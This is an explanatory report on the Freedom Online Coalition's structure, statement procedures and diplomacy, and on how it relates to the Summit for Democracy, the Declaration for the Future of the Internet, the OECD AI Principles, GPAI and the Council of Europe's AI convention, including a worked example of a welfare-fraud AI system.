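# The Freedom Online Coalition and other democracy-and-technology initiatives

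## What is the Freedom Online Coalition, and which other initiatives cover the same ground?

The Freedom Online Coalition (FOC) is a group of 41 governments that coordinate their diplomacy on human rights online. Its members exchange information, try to agree on positions before negotiations at the United Nations and elsewhere, and publish statements on subjects such as internet shutdowns, surveillance, disinformation and artificial intelligence. The coalition is not based on a treaty and cannot make binding rules. Since 2019, governments have set up five other initiatives that deal with some of the same subjects and involve many of the same countries: the Summit for Democracy, the Declaration for the Future of the Internet, the OECD AI Principles, the Global Partnership on AI and the Council of Europe's convention on AI.

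The Freedom Online Coalition began at a conference in The Hague in December 2011. Uri Rosenthal, the Dutch foreign minister, hosted the conference, and Hillary Clinton, then US secretary of state, gave a keynote speech. Fifteen countries endorsed a declaration there and, by the coalition's own account, agreed to create an "informal diplomatic space" in which governments would regularly share ideas, good practice and support for projects.

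In the declaration, the founders of the Freedom Online Coalition also recalled that "the human rights that people have offline enjoy the same protection online", the principle on which the coalition still rests. It means that existing rights, chiefly those in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the treaties that followed it, apply to a blog post or a group chat as they do to a newspaper or a public meeting, and that a government needs the same justification to restrict them online as offline. It creates no new digital rights. The UN Human Rights Council adopted the same principle in a resolution in July 2012. The founders also promised to help people in repressive countries with project aid and to press technology companies over exports that governments could use for repression.

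Membership has nearly tripled since then. The Freedom Online Coalition's *Fact Sheet* for 2026 lists 41 members, of which 25 are European (counting Armenia and Georgia), five Latin American, four African and four Asian. The other three are Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The count excludes the United States, which chaired the coalition in 2023 and left in early 2026. Taiwan, which joined in 2023, is the only observer. Observers may attend meetings and sign some statements, but they cannot vote, block decisions or chair the coalition.

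### How the coalition works

One government chairs the coalition for a year, with the option of a second. Switzerland took over from Estonia in January 2026. The chair's main task is the Program of Action, a plan of the year's priorities and activities, which it drafts in consultation with the other members and the coalition's outside advisers. The Swiss plan aims to strengthen the coalition's role in global negotiations on digital governance, continue its work on threats to internet freedom, and find practical ways to give companies, civil society and technical experts a real say in digital policy (the "multistakeholder" approach). When the steering committee discussed the draft in December 2025, the Support Unit pointed out that the chair is left with any activity that no other government volunteers to lead, according to the Freedom Online Coalition's minutes, *FOC Steering Committee Monthly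 Meeting #11 2025* (2026).

The Steering Committee is a smaller group of members that advises the chair, helps to draft statements and proposes new members. It may include up to a third of the membership, plus the previous and the next chair. The committee had 14 seats for 2026 but only ten members: Armenia, Estonia, Germany, Ghana, Luxembourg, Moldova, the Netherlands, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom (Freedom Online Coalition, 2026). Denmark gave up its seat for lack of resources but stayed in the coalition. The empty seats suggest that some ministries have few officials to spare for a body of this kind, not necessarily that they lack interest.

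Global Partners Digital, a London-based organisation, has run the coalition's Support Unit since the beginning. The unit's staff take minutes, circulate drafts, assess membership applications and report each year on how much of the Program of Action the members have carried out.

The coalition created its Advisory Network in 2018 to bring in people from outside government. The network has 30 members from civil society, universities, business and the technical community, who serve for two years. They have no vote, but they can propose subjects for statements, comment on drafts and send governments unsolicited advice. In 2023, for example, they advised on negotiations for a UN convention on cybercrime and for the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation.

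Task forces do much of the detailed work. The Steering Committee sets them up for one calendar year at a time, and each must have at least one concrete diplomatic goal. Outsiders can lead them alongside governments. For example, Germany, the Netherlands and the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law, a non-governmental organisation, co-lead the task force on AI and human rights. The coalition also has networks in Geneva, New York, Paris and Vienna, made up of diplomats whom members have already posted there. They meet to compare positions, for instance before a UN session.

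In August 2023 the members revised the terms of reference, the coalition's governing document, and agreed on three working methods: information and knowledge sharing, diplomatic coordination, and advocacy (Freedom Online Coalition, 2023). Information and knowledge sharing happens mostly through "learning calls", which are online briefings for officials. One in February 2026 covered technical standards for AI and had speakers from two international standards bodies. Diplomatic coordination covers joint positions and quick responses to human rights violations. For example, members met in Geneva on 19 February 2026 to prepare for a session of the Human Rights Council. Advocacy is the public part of the work and includes events, speeches in UN bodies, joint protests to other governments and, above all, statements.

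Outsiders have also tended to value the coalition's less visible work. *An introduction to the Freedom Online Coalition* (2022), by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council in Washington, lists private and public diplomacy among the benefits for members, along with a trusted setting for working with companies and civil society. These benefits are harder for outsiders to check than how many members signed a public statement.

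### How members adopt a joint statement

A statement starts with a written proposal from a member or the Advisory Network. If the chair takes up the proposal, it asks one member to write a draft, normally within thirty days. The Steering Committee then has seven days to comment, and the whole coalition sees the text before it goes to a "silence procedure". Under this method, common in diplomacy, the text passes unless a member objects in writing, with reasons, before a deadline. Members usually have fifteen days to object, or five working days if the matter is urgent. The coalition issues approved statements in the name of all its members.

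A single objection prevents the coalition from issuing a statement on behalf of all its members. The lead drafter may then invite members to opt in one by one, and the statement goes out on behalf of those that do. The terms of reference reserve the word "joint" for texts backed by the whole coalition, but in practice the coalition also uses "joint statement" for texts that members have signed individually. Readers have to look for a list of signatories to tell which is which.

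Statements about a particular country are also supposed to be reserved for exceptional cases, in which violations are repeated and publicly documented and the chair judges that a prompt public response is essential.

Iran met that test in early 2026. Protests began there on 28 December 2025, and on 8 January the authorities cut off almost all internet and communications services. Switzerland drafted a statement, which had gone to every member by the Steering Committee's meeting on 28 January, with a deadline of 2 February to opt in. The Freedom Online Coalition's *FOC Steering Committee Monthly Meeting #1 2026* (2026) records the bargaining. Sweden praised the draft and wanted its strong language kept. The United Kingdom passed on a concern about one phrase. Armenia, which had just joined the committee, would not sign because it does not take part in statements about individual countries.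 The Netherlands asked how many governments had to opt in before the statement could be published, and the Support Unit replied that past practice was to recommend at least half the membership. The terms of reference set no such threshold.

The Freedom Online Coalition's *Joint Statement on Internet Shutdowns in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) was published on 4 February, signed by 26 members and Taiwan. That was 27 days after the shutdown began, which is slow for an emergency but about half the time the ordinary timetable allows. The signatories called on Iran to restore full access immediately and to refrain from further shutdowns, blocking and filtering. They described the shutdown as cover for a violent crackdown and listed its other effects, including lost access to emergency services and difficulty documenting abuses.

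Fifteen of the 41 members are missing from the published list of signatories: Argentina, Armenia, Cabo Verde, Colombia, Georgia, Ghana, Italy, Kenya, the Maldives, Mexico, Mongolia, Norway, South Korea, Spain and Tunisia. No African member signed, while 20 of the 25 European ones did. Some of the absent members may not have disagreed with the statement, since a ministry may simply have failed to clear the text in time. Only Armenia's reason is on record. Three weeks later the statement was still open for signature, and members hoped to find more supporters through the Geneva network, according to the Freedom Online Coalition's *FOC Steering Committee Monthly Meeting #2 2026* (2026). The text opens with "We, the members of the Freedom Online Coalition", although the terms of reference prescribe a different formula for opt-in statements, which makes clear that only the listed governments are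 speaking.

### Binding and non-binding instruments

None of these texts is legally binding, even those that all the members support. States usually accept binding obligations under international law by signing a treaty and then ratifying it, which means formally consenting to be bound. A state that breaks such an obligation violates international law, even if no court can act on it. These texts are political commitments, so a government that ignores one may face embarrassment or criticism from its partners, but it does not break international law by doing so.

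The Freedom Online Coalition's members never gave it the power to create legally binding obligations. They joined by letter and can leave the same way. If a member neglects its commitments, the others can at most review its record and, if none of them objects, end its membership. The coalition's report on 2023 described its principles on government use of surveillance technologies, one of its more detailed texts, as voluntary and "non-legally binding".

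The Iran statement shows how a non-binding declaration and a binding treaty can work together. It places no legal obligations on Iran, which is not a member of the coalition, or on the 26 governments that signed it. But the signatories based their case on the articles on expression, assembly and association in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which binds Iran because Iran has ratified it. The statement added the public judgement of 26 governments that Iran had breached the covenant.

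### Five neighbouring initiatives

The other initiatives differ from the coalition, and from one another, in what kind of thing they are.

The Summit for Democracy is a series of meetings between governments that the United States began in December 2021. Participants made pledges on democracy at home and abroad. Unlike the coalition, the summit had no fixed membership, and governments took part by invitation.

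The Declaration for the Future of the Internet is a non-binding statement of principles for an open and secure internet that the United States and 60 partners launched in April 2022.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted the OECD AI Principles in 2019 as a recommendation that sets standards for trustworthy AI. The principles are not legally binding either, but an established organisation with a permanent staff supports them.

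The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) is a group of governments that does applied work on AI policy. Governments launched it in 2020 and merged it with the OECD's AI work in 2024.

The Council of Europe's AI convention is a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened it for signature in September 2024. It is the only one of the five initiatives that can create legal obligations, which apply to the states that ratify it.

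The same governments turn up in several of these initiatives partly because of who they are. Of the coalition's 41 members, 31 also belong to the OECD and 25 to the Council of Europe. Admission rules also make it easier for a government that has joined one such body to join another. Countries need a good human rights record to join the coalition, and the Support Unit also looks at whether an applicant is in good standing in other initiatives on democracy and open government. The Media Freedom Coalition, a similar group of governments concerned with journalism, counts membership of the Freedom Online Coalition in an applicant's favour under its *terms of reference*.

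The coalition's members set it up partly to coordinate what they do in other organisations, so attending those organisations' meetings is part of their officials' job. At the Steering Committee's meeting in January 2026, members repeatedly discussed work in other forums. Switzerland, which was also chairing the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe that year, described its work with the Council of Europe on AI. Luxembourg noted that the first round of reporting on the AI convention was due in 2026 and circulated the draft declaration of an AI summit in India. Armenia announced that it would sign the convention.

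The people involved are not always from foreign ministries. The Swiss official who presented the 2026 Program of Action heads his country's communications office, and AI policy often belongs to ministries of economy or technology. Shared membership also does not guarantee that the organisations cooperate. Eighteen of the coalition's members are in the European Union, yet Estonia told the same January meeting that several attempts to engage the EU had proved difficult.

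## How did the coalition work with the Summit for Democracy and the Declaration for the Future of the Internet?

The United States tied the Freedom Online Coalition to the Summit for Democracy from the Summit's first day, 9 December 2021, when President Joe Biden announced the Presidential Initiative for Democratic Renewal. His government planned to spend up to $424.4 million on this package of policies and foreign aid in the coming year. One of the package's five parts dealt with technology, and in it the United States promised to strengthen the coalition, seek new members and "deepen the Coalition's diplomatic efforts", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet Announcing the Presidential Initiative for Democratic Renewal* (2021). The promise had no budget, but other technology items did, including up to $4 million for tools that help people get around internet censorship.

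Leaders from 100 governments made pledges at the Summit to resist authoritarianism, fight corruption and protect human rights. According to the White House's *Summit for Democracy Summary of Proceedings* (2021), governments were to carry out these pledges during a "Year of Action" before a second Summit. Governments with similar pledges would form "Democracy Cohorts" that might work with outside funders and experts. Samantha Power, head of the US aid agency USAID, also announced technology projects that smaller groups of countries would run. In one, the United States, Canada and Denmark would develop "rules of the road" for surveillance technology.

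### The US chairship of 2023

The United States helped found the coalition in 2011 but did not chair it until January 2023, when it took over from Canada. Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, had announced the plan in June 2022. The White House described the chairship as a way to carry out the 2021 pledge.

The coalition grew from 35 members to 38 that year, when Slovakia, Iceland and South Korea joined. Chile had become the 35th member shortly before. In remarks that the Atlantic Council published, a US official linked the search for further members to Biden's commitment. The remarks show that the United States was trying to expand the coalition, but not that US diplomacy persuaded any particular country to apply.

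The United States also proposed the review of the terms of reference that led to the three working methods. Members used the review to strengthen the rules on holding one another to account and to provide for a "troika", in which the previous, current and next chairs coordinate their plans. A new chair can rewrite the coalition's priorities every January, so the troika makes unfinished work more likely to continue after the handover.

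Members adopted five texts by consensus during the year. In one, they called on all states to promise publicly not to restrict the internet around elections. Another, the Donor Principles for Human Rights in the Digital Age, began at the second Summit in March 2023, when USAID announced that it would develop such principles with its partners. In April the coalition revived its Funding Coordination Group, with USAID and Canada's International Development Research Centre as co-chairs. The group drafted the principles and received 31 public submissions on them, and the coalition published the final text in October. Its central idea is that donors should pay for digital technology and data collection only when they can protect people against misuse.

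Working-level officials from the two initiatives also met. Coalition members gathered in Washington in March 2023 alongside the second Summit. In June the coalition's task force on internet shutdowns invited members of a Summit cohort to a meeting in Costa Rica, and it stayed in touch with the cohort on technology for democracy. In August the coalition set up a task force on trustworthy information online, which Denmark chaired with the Wikimedia Foundation. The task force continued the work of a group from Tech for Democracy, a Danish programme that Prime Minister Mette Frederiksen had presented at the first Summit.

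Most of this information comes from the Freedom Online Coalition's own report on the year, which opens with a letter from the US chair. The letter also mentions 16 panels and a meeting with 11 ministers at the UN General Assembly. These figures show how active the coalition was, but not whether any government changed its behaviour as a result.

### The surveillance principles

The best example of cooperation is a set of principles on surveillance that governments drafted in the coalition and promoted at the Summit. The principles seem to have started with a plan that the United States announced with Canada and Denmark in 2021. The United States led the drafting, and all 36 governments then in the coalition agreed to the text.

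The Freedom Online Coalition's *Guiding Principles on Government Use of Surveillance Technologies* (2023) cover three practices:

- using internet controls to suppress human rights and unjustly limit access to information;
- combining video surveillance with AI to identify and monitor people persistently without a proper legal basis;
- using big-data analysis to enforce laws in a discriminatory way or to target journalists, dissidents and vulnerable groups.

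Under the principles, surveillance should comply with domestic law and international obligations, and people who suffer abuses should be able to seek redress from a court or another body. Officials should not target anyone solely because of characteristics such as race, religion or political opinion. If a surveillance system uses AI, its developers should try to prevent bias starting at the design stage, and the agency that deploys it should keep checking for discriminatory effects.

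Under other principles, agencies should collect and keep only the data they need for a specific, legitimate purpose. Private contractors that handle the data should have to disclose breaches and face penalties for misuse. Governments should test their equipment, train the people who use it and explain to the public which laws allow surveillance. The principles also encourage governments to keep logs so that an oversight body can later find out who did what.

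The principles still leave governments a lot of discretion. Governments may use facial recognition when it is "lawful and appropriate in the circumstances", and they may withhold information to protect police work or national security. The principles cover only the three practices and do not require governments to report on how well they comply.

Separately from the three practices, the United States dealt with commercial spyware, which private firms sell to governments for breaking into phones and computers. DFRLab's *What to expect from the world's democratic tech alliance* (2023) reports that Biden restricted his own government's use of spyware by executive order in the week of the second Summit, on the same day that the deputy secretary of state previewed US plans at an event about the coalition. The White House then announced a joint statement against the misuse of spyware and named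 ten other governments that supported it, all of them coalition members. A smaller group could act without waiting for all 36 members to agree.

Eight Summit participants outside the coalition endorsed the surveillance principles at the launch: Albania, Bulgaria, Croatia, Ecuador, Iceland, Kosovo, Malta and North Macedonia. By the end of 2023 Iceland had joined the coalition, and Colombia, Greece, Slovenia and Ukraine had endorsed the principles, bringing the number of outside supporters to 11. The Summit therefore let the coalition win support for a finished text without reopening negotiations. In October 2023 the United States spoke on the subject again at the UN Human Rights Council. It did so on behalf of 59 countries, according to the Freedom Online Coalition's *Joint Statement Presented at the 54th Session* (2023), so at least 21 of them were not coalition members.

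Colombia and Slovenia have since joined the coalition, but this does not prove that the Summit recruited them. Both had endorsed the Declaration for the Future of the Internet in April 2022, almost a year before the second Summit, so they already supported similar ideas. Eight of the nine other outside endorsers of the principles had also endorsed the Declaration, and none of those eight has joined. Armenia and Cabo Verde joined after 2023 without having been among the 11. The United States had also been looking for new members since 2021, and it could approach governments directly as well as at the Summit. Working together on the principles may have helped bring Colombia and Slovenia in, but confirming this would require knowing why they applied.

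### From an alliance to a declaration

The Declaration for the Future of the Internet began as a plan for something closer to a rival to the coalition. In September 2021, a leaked document showed that the Biden administration was working on an "Alliance for the Future of the Internet". The Internet Governance Project, an academic research group in the United States, warned that the plan might itself help fragment the internet. The White House planned to launch the alliance at the first Summit for Democracy but postponed it. Activists and some US officials had argued that it would take scarce resources from existing forums, according to Brookings' *How Biden can make his internet freedom agenda a success*.

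Tim Wu, the White House adviser in charge of the plan, discussed it that month at the Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN meeting open to governments, companies and civil society. By April 2022 the proposed alliance had become a declaration. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reported that the idea had gained momentum after Russia threatened to disconnect from the global internet.

The United States and 60 partners launched the Declaration for the Future of the Internet on 28 April 2022. The partners included the European Commission, all 27 EU member states and Taiwan, but only three African countries: Cabo Verde, Kenya and Niger. Hendrix (2022) pointed out in *International Coalition Launches Declaration for the Future of the Internet* that the document is only two and a half pages long and consists mostly of broad values and goals.

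*A Declaration for the Future of the Internet* includes some specific commitments. Governments say they intend to refrain from shutting down the internet, blocking lawful content and using covert information campaigns to undermine elections. They also reject unlawful surveillance, including the use of algorithms for "social score cards" or for detaining people before they have committed a crime. Human rights are one of the Declaration's five themes, along with a global internet, affordable access, trust and multistakeholder internet governance. It also covers cybercrime, online scams, fair competition and the internet's environmental footprint, so it goes well beyond the coalition's usual subjects.

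The signatories promised to turn these non-binding principles into "concrete policies and actions" but set no deadlines and created no body to check on progress. The European Commission and the Czech government, which then held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU, organised the main follow-up event in November 2022. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told participants that the United States would put the Declaration into practice through its chairship of the Freedom Online Coalition and through the next Summit, according to the White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Participation* (2022).

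Later that month, at an Internet Governance Forum session on the text, Wu explained why only governments had been invited to sign. He said technical experts and companies had long had norms for running the internet, but there were no comparable norms for how states should behave towards it. A speaker from the Association for Progressive Communications, a network of civil society groups, agreed that there was a gap but objected to how governments had filled it. The forum's transcript, *Declaration for the Future of the Internet* (2022), records her saying that many countries in the global South dislike being asked to sign a text that others have already written. This may help explain why so few African governments had signed. Access Now, a digital rights group, also complained about the lack of consultation.

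### Did the coalition's work shape the Declaration?

The State Department said in *The United States Assumes the 2023 Chairship of the Freedom Online Coalition* (2023) that the coalition's work "forms the basis of the human rights pillar" of the Declaration. The release gives no examples, and the department had a reason to stress the coalition's importance because the United States was taking over the chair.

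The Declaration's signatories promise to respect human rights "both online and offline", which echoes the coalition's founding principle. But by 2022 this idea was no longer specific to the coalition, and the drafters could just as well have taken it from the UN Human Rights Council. Pearse O'Donohue, a European Commission official, told the forum that year that the Declaration's principles were "already common currency" among people who work on internet governance.

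Other parts of the human rights section in the Declaration for the Future of the Internet, such as those on social scoring, pre-crime detention and how platforms should remove harmful content, have no obvious source in the coalition's founding declaration. The Declaration's closing paragraph mentions the coalition, but last in a long list of bodies whose work the signatories take into account, after the UN, the G7, the OECD and others.

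The coalition published the Ottawa Agenda, an update of its general principles, around the end of 2022 and its surveillance principles in March 2023, so neither can have been a basis for the Declaration of April 2022. The surveillance principles do, however, spell out in detail what the Declaration covers in one sentence about unlawful surveillance. The State Department's claim is therefore plausible for the general principle that human rights apply online, but the texts do not show that the coalition supplied the rest of the section. There is better evidence that the Declaration influenced the coalition, since Sullivan had said in advance that the United States would use its chairship to act on the Declaration.

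### After the Seoul Summit

South Korea hosted the third Summit for Democracy in Seoul in March 2024. That month, USAID's *2024 PIDR Fact Sheet* (2024) still presented the Presidential Initiative for Democratic Renewal as a leading US programme. It is unclear whether the Summit process has continued in any form since then, or whether anyone still follows up on the pledges. The surveillance and donor principles are safer than most Summit projects because the coalition that published them has continued without the United States.

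The Declaration has no secretariat either. The nearest equivalent is the Global Initiative on the Future of the Internet, which the EU launched in July 2024 to promote it. The EU pays for the project and the European University Institute in Florence runs it. It was due to last two years (European Union, 2024). The European University Institute's *Global Initiative on the Future of the Internet* describes plans for workshops, policy advice and a network of supporters from business, civil society and the technical community. The researchers also looked for five outside authors to report on how governments in different regions were carrying out the Declaration. This is more follow-up than the signatories had arranged, but a university project cannot convene governments or hold them to their promises as a secretariat working for them might.

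Few governments seem to have signed the Declaration after its first year. It had 60 partners besides the United States at its launch and nearly 70 by November 2022. In July 2024 the EU put the number at 70, not counting itself. An undated list on the European Commission's *Declaration for the Future of the Internet* page includes nine countries that were not launch partners, among them the coalition members Chile, Mexico, Norway and South Korea. The list does not include Taiwan, which the White House named as a partner at the launch.

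The Florence project was still active in October 2026, but the European University Institute's description of it no longer mentioned the Declaration by name. The institute now said the project helped turn "global digital commitments" into practical policies.

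## How do the coalition's AI statements relate to the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI and the Council of Europe?

The Freedom Online Coalition published joint statements on AI in 2020, 2024 and 2025. The 2020 and 2024 statements refer to the OECD AI Principles, and the 2024 and 2025 statements refer to the Council of Europe's AI convention. None of them mentions the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI).

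The Freedom Online Coalition issued its first AI statement, the *FOC Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2020), in November 2020 on behalf of all 32 member governments at the time. Canada led the drafting, according to Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs' *Artificial intelligence and human rights contribute to sustainable development* (2020). The statement mainly concerns the use of AI to identify people at a distance, for example with facial recognition, and to moderate online content automatically.

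The 2020 statement draws heavily on the OECD. It takes its definition of an AI system from the OECD's 2019 recommendation and advises governments to consider the OECD's "human-centered values" when writing AI laws and strategies. It also recommends the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies, and three of its six footnotes cite OECD documents. The Council of Europe's convention did not exist yet. The statement does not mention GPAI, although Canada had helped to found it five months earlier.

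Antony Blinken announced the second statement in September 2024 at an event alongside the UN General Assembly. Member governments, the Advisory Network and the coalition's task force on AI had commented on the draft, according to the Freedom Online Coalition's *FOC Issues Joint Statement on Responsible Government Practices for AI Technologies*. The statement covers AI that governments build, buy or use.

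The Freedom Online Coalition's *Joint Statement on Responsible Government Practices for AI Technologies* (2024) lists the OECD AI Principles, a UNESCO recommendation, several UN resolutions and the coalition's own earlier texts as similar non-binding instruments. It describes the Council of Europe's convention as a framework with "even more robust safeguards". The convention had opened for signature earlier in the month the statement was issued, and the United States was one of the first to sign.

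The coalition launched the third statement, the *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2025), on 25 June 2025 at the Internet Governance Forum in Lillestrøm, Norway. The statement welcomed the convention and promised support for efforts in line with its principles. It did not mention the OECD. Most of its requests to international organisations concerned the UN. It called for human rights to be written into the mandates of two new UN bodies, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and for the UN's human rights office to have a larger role.

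Timing probably explains much of this shift. In June 2025 UN members were still negotiating how the Dialogue and the panel would work, so a statement might influence the result. The OECD had finished revising its principles a year earlier. Leaving out the OECD therefore does not show that the signatories valued its principles less than before.

Unlike its predecessors, the 2025 statement represents only the governments that signed it, which were 24 members and Taiwan. The United States did not sign, and neither did any African member, including Ghana, whose representative spoke at the launch, according to Digital Watch's *Open Forum #75 Shaping Global AI Governance Through Multistakeholder Action* (2025). Japan, Moldova and the host country, Norway, did not sign either. But all three had already signed the Council of Europe's convention, which requires more of them, so opposition to human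 rights rules for AI is unlikely to be the reason.

### The OECD AI Principles and GPAI

The OECD AI Principles are addressed to "AI actors", meaning the organisations and people who develop, deploy or operate AI systems. These can be companies or public agencies. There are five principles:

- AI should benefit people and the planet.
- AI actors should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy.
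- They should be open about how their systems work.
- Systems should be robust, secure and safe.
- AI actors should be accountable for their systems.

Five further recommendations cover government support for AI through research funding, data and computing infrastructure, regulation, training for workers and international cooperation. This economic side of the OECD recommendation has little equivalent in the coalition's statements. The recommendation has 47 adherents, including the EU and several countries outside the OECD.

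Ministers revised the principles in May 2024, partly in response to AI systems that generate text and images. The new version deals more directly with misinformation and misuse, and calls for ways to override, repair or safely shut down a system that threatens to cause undue harm.

The OECD updated its definition of an AI system in November 2023. The older definition, which the coalition quoted in 2020, covered systems that pursue "human-defined objectives" and produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. The new one adds content to the list of outputs and allows for implicit objectives. The Council of Europe's convention adopts nearly the same wording, so the treaty's scope depends on a definition from a non-binding OECD text. That is a closer connection than any between the coalition's statements and the other instruments.

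GPAI also grew out of the OECD recommendation. Its founders, 14 countries and the EU, promised in a joint statement to support AI that respects human rights and democratic values "as elaborated in the OECD Recommendation on AI" (Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, 2020). The partnership was meant to put such principles into practice. It brought together experts from universities, companies, civil society and governments for projects on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work and innovation. The OECD hosted its secretariat from the start.

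In July 2024 GPAI's members and the OECD agreed to combine their AI work in a single partnership, which kept the GPAI name. GPAI members outside the OECD, such as India and Singapore, take part as equals with OECD countries.

GPAI's merger with the OECD came two months before the coalition's second AI statement, so the drafters may have thought that a reference to the OECD was enough. GPAI had also produced research and practical tools, and there is less reason to cite those in a statement about governments' obligations than to cite a treaty or a set of principles. Neither explanation is on record.

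### The Council of Europe's convention

The convention covers AI systems from design to decommissioning when a public authority, or a company working for one, is responsible for them. Each party must also address the risks from other private companies, but it can choose how. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's main obligations to companies directly. The EU will rely on its AI Act, while Ukraine has chosen to take "other appropriate measures".

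Parties to the convention must protect human dignity, equality and privacy and ensure transparency and accountability. They must also manage the risks of AI, provide remedies for human rights violations and set up effective oversight. The convention does not ban any particular use of AI, but *Swiss AI Regulation*, by the law firm Homburger, explains that governments must assess whether specific rules are needed, possibly including a ban or a moratorium.

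The convention has three main exemptions. Parties do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law. The convention does not cover national defence. It also does not cover research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

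The convention is not yet in force. According to the Council of Europe, it will enter into force just over three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe member states. In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so the convention still needed four more ratifications, at least three of them by member states. Even if all four had followed immediately, it could not have entered into force before February 2027.

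Nine of the coalition's members have signed the convention, and the EU's signature covers another 18. The United States has left the coalition but is still listed as a signatory.

Switzerland, the coalition's current chair, shows why ratification takes time. Its government decided in February 2025 to ratify the convention and is now drafting a law on transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment. Homburger expected the public consultation on the draft by the end of 2026, but *Artificial intelligence*, a page by the federal communications office (OFCOM), gives spring 2027. Parliament can consider the law only after the consultation.

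### How the texts would apply to a benefits system

The instruments differ most visibly on assessing a government AI system's possible effects on people's rights before officials start using it.

| | OECD AI Principles | Coalition's 2024 statement | Council of Europe convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is bound** | No one legally; adherents make a political commitment | No one legally; members make a political pledge | States and the EU, if they ratify and once the convention is in force |
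| **What must happen before use** | AI actors should manage risks at every stage of a system's life | Governments should assess each high-risk system and not deploy it if the risks are incompatible with human rights | Parties must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks, with testing before first use where appropriate |
| **Remedy** | People whom a system harms should get information that lets them challenge its output | Governments should notify people of harmful decisions and offer human review and an effective remedy, if appropriate | Parties must make effective remedies available for human rights violations and let people complain to an authority |
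| **National security** | No specific exemption | Excluded | Parties may exclude it; national defence is outside the convention |

Suppose a welfare ministry wants to buy an AI system that picks out benefit claims for fraud checks. Under the OECD AI Principles, the ministry and the supplier should both manage the risks to claimants' rights and make sure people can oversee the system. Claimants should be able to get enough information to challenge a result. The principles do not set out a separate assessment before use, so the ministry would have to decide what to check and when.

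The coalition's 2024 statement is much more specific. It names public benefits as an area where AI is more likely to affect people's rights or safety. The ministry should first consider whether AI suits the task at all, how the system might fail and whom a failure would hurt most. It should look at where the data came from and whether they represent the people who claim benefits. It could then test the system under realistic conditions, perhaps in a small pilot, and check whether it wrongly flags people more often because of their race, disability or gender.

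If the ministry went ahead, it should monitor the system and train staff not to defer to its results automatically. It should tell claimants when the system has contributed to a decision against them. The contract should hold the supplier to the same standards, so that the ministry does not avoid its responsibilities by outsourcing. Many of these steps are qualified by phrases such as "may include" or "as appropriate". Claimants could not sue over a breach of the statement itself.

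Under the convention, a state would have to ensure that the system's risks are assessed and reduced. Its measures should take account of how severe and likely the harm is and, where appropriate, the views of people who might be affected. They must also provide for monitoring and documentation. Claimants would be entitled to enough information to contest a decision that relied substantially on the system. However, each state can decide which laws or procedures to use, and the convention does not create an international court to hear complaints. Instead, parties report to one another at a conference.

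The coalition was therefore right that the convention offers stronger safeguards, in the sense that it imposes legal duties. But the coalition's statement gives more practical detail to an official who has to carry out an assessment. A government could use the statement's steps to help meet its obligations under the convention. It could also use HUDERIA, an optional method that the Council of Europe adopted in November 2024 for assessing AI's effects on human rights, so it would not depend on the coalition for guidance.

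The protection would be much weaker if an intelligence service used similar software to screen travellers. The coalition's 2024 statement would not apply, because members decided that national security uses were "best addressed through separate processes". A party to the convention could also exclude the system from it, although the party's other human rights obligations would still apply. The OECD AI Principles have no specific exemption for national security, but no one could enforce them.

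The exclusion is unusual among the coalition's own AI statements. In 2020, members insisted that even national security laws affecting online platforms must comply with human rights law, and the 2025 statement has no general exemption for national security.

### The task force on AI and human rights

The coalition's task force on AI and human rights links the statements to the work of other organisations. It commented on the 2024 statement and helped present the 2025 one. Task force co-chair Zach Lampell of the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law opened the launch session, according to the transcript in the Internet Governance Forum's *Open Forum #75 Shaping Global AI Governance Through Multistakeholder Action* (2025).

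In February 2026, at the India AI Impact Summit, the task force organised a session on AI in digital public infrastructure, meaning shared systems such as digital identity and payments that many public services rely on. The Netherlands reported back to the Steering Committee, and the Freedom Online Coalition's minutes summarise the discussion. Participants treated AI in these systems as a question of public trust and democratic legitimacy as well as a technical one. They called for transparency, human oversight and ways to review decisions that rely on AI, all of which the coalition had recommended in 2024. The minutes record no agreement or joint project from the session.

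The Netherlands also said officials had learned from the task force's online briefing on AI standards that technical standards give useful guidance but cannot replace binding law, and that engineers and human rights specialists often use different "languages". This difference is a practical problem for the coalition because a treaty may require a system to be fair without defining how an engineer should measure fairness. Briefings may help diplomats follow such discussions, but they do not give the coalition a formal role in writing the standards.

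### The July 2026 statement

At the same Steering Committee meeting, Switzerland proposed a joint statement for the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, due in July. Governments and the Advisory Network would both contribute to the text. Members broadly welcomed the idea and suggested making human rights, particularly freedom of expression, a central theme. They also asked how to organise the drafting and how to respect the neutrality of the Dialogue's co-chairs.

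The Dialogue drew more than 3,000 participants to Geneva on 6 and 7 July, including delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* (2026). It therefore gave the coalition an audience well beyond its own members and those of the OECD.

The statement called for human rights impact assessments, human oversight, independent scrutiny and access to remedies. CADE's *Freedom Online Coalition calls for rights-based AI governance at UN dialogue* (2026) reported that it also urged the Dialogue to connect existing processes rather than create parallel ones. CADE's examples of these processes are UNESCO's work, the Internet Governance Forum, the Global Digital Compact and the World Summit on the Information Society, all from the UN system. They do not include the OECD, GPAI or the Council of Europe.

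Other recommendations went further into development policy than the coalition's 2020 statement had, calling for more investment in training and technical cooperation for developing countries, and for support for the African Union's AI strategy. Poorer countries often lack the infrastructure and expertise to participate fully in negotiations on AI, so an invitation alone may not give them much influence.

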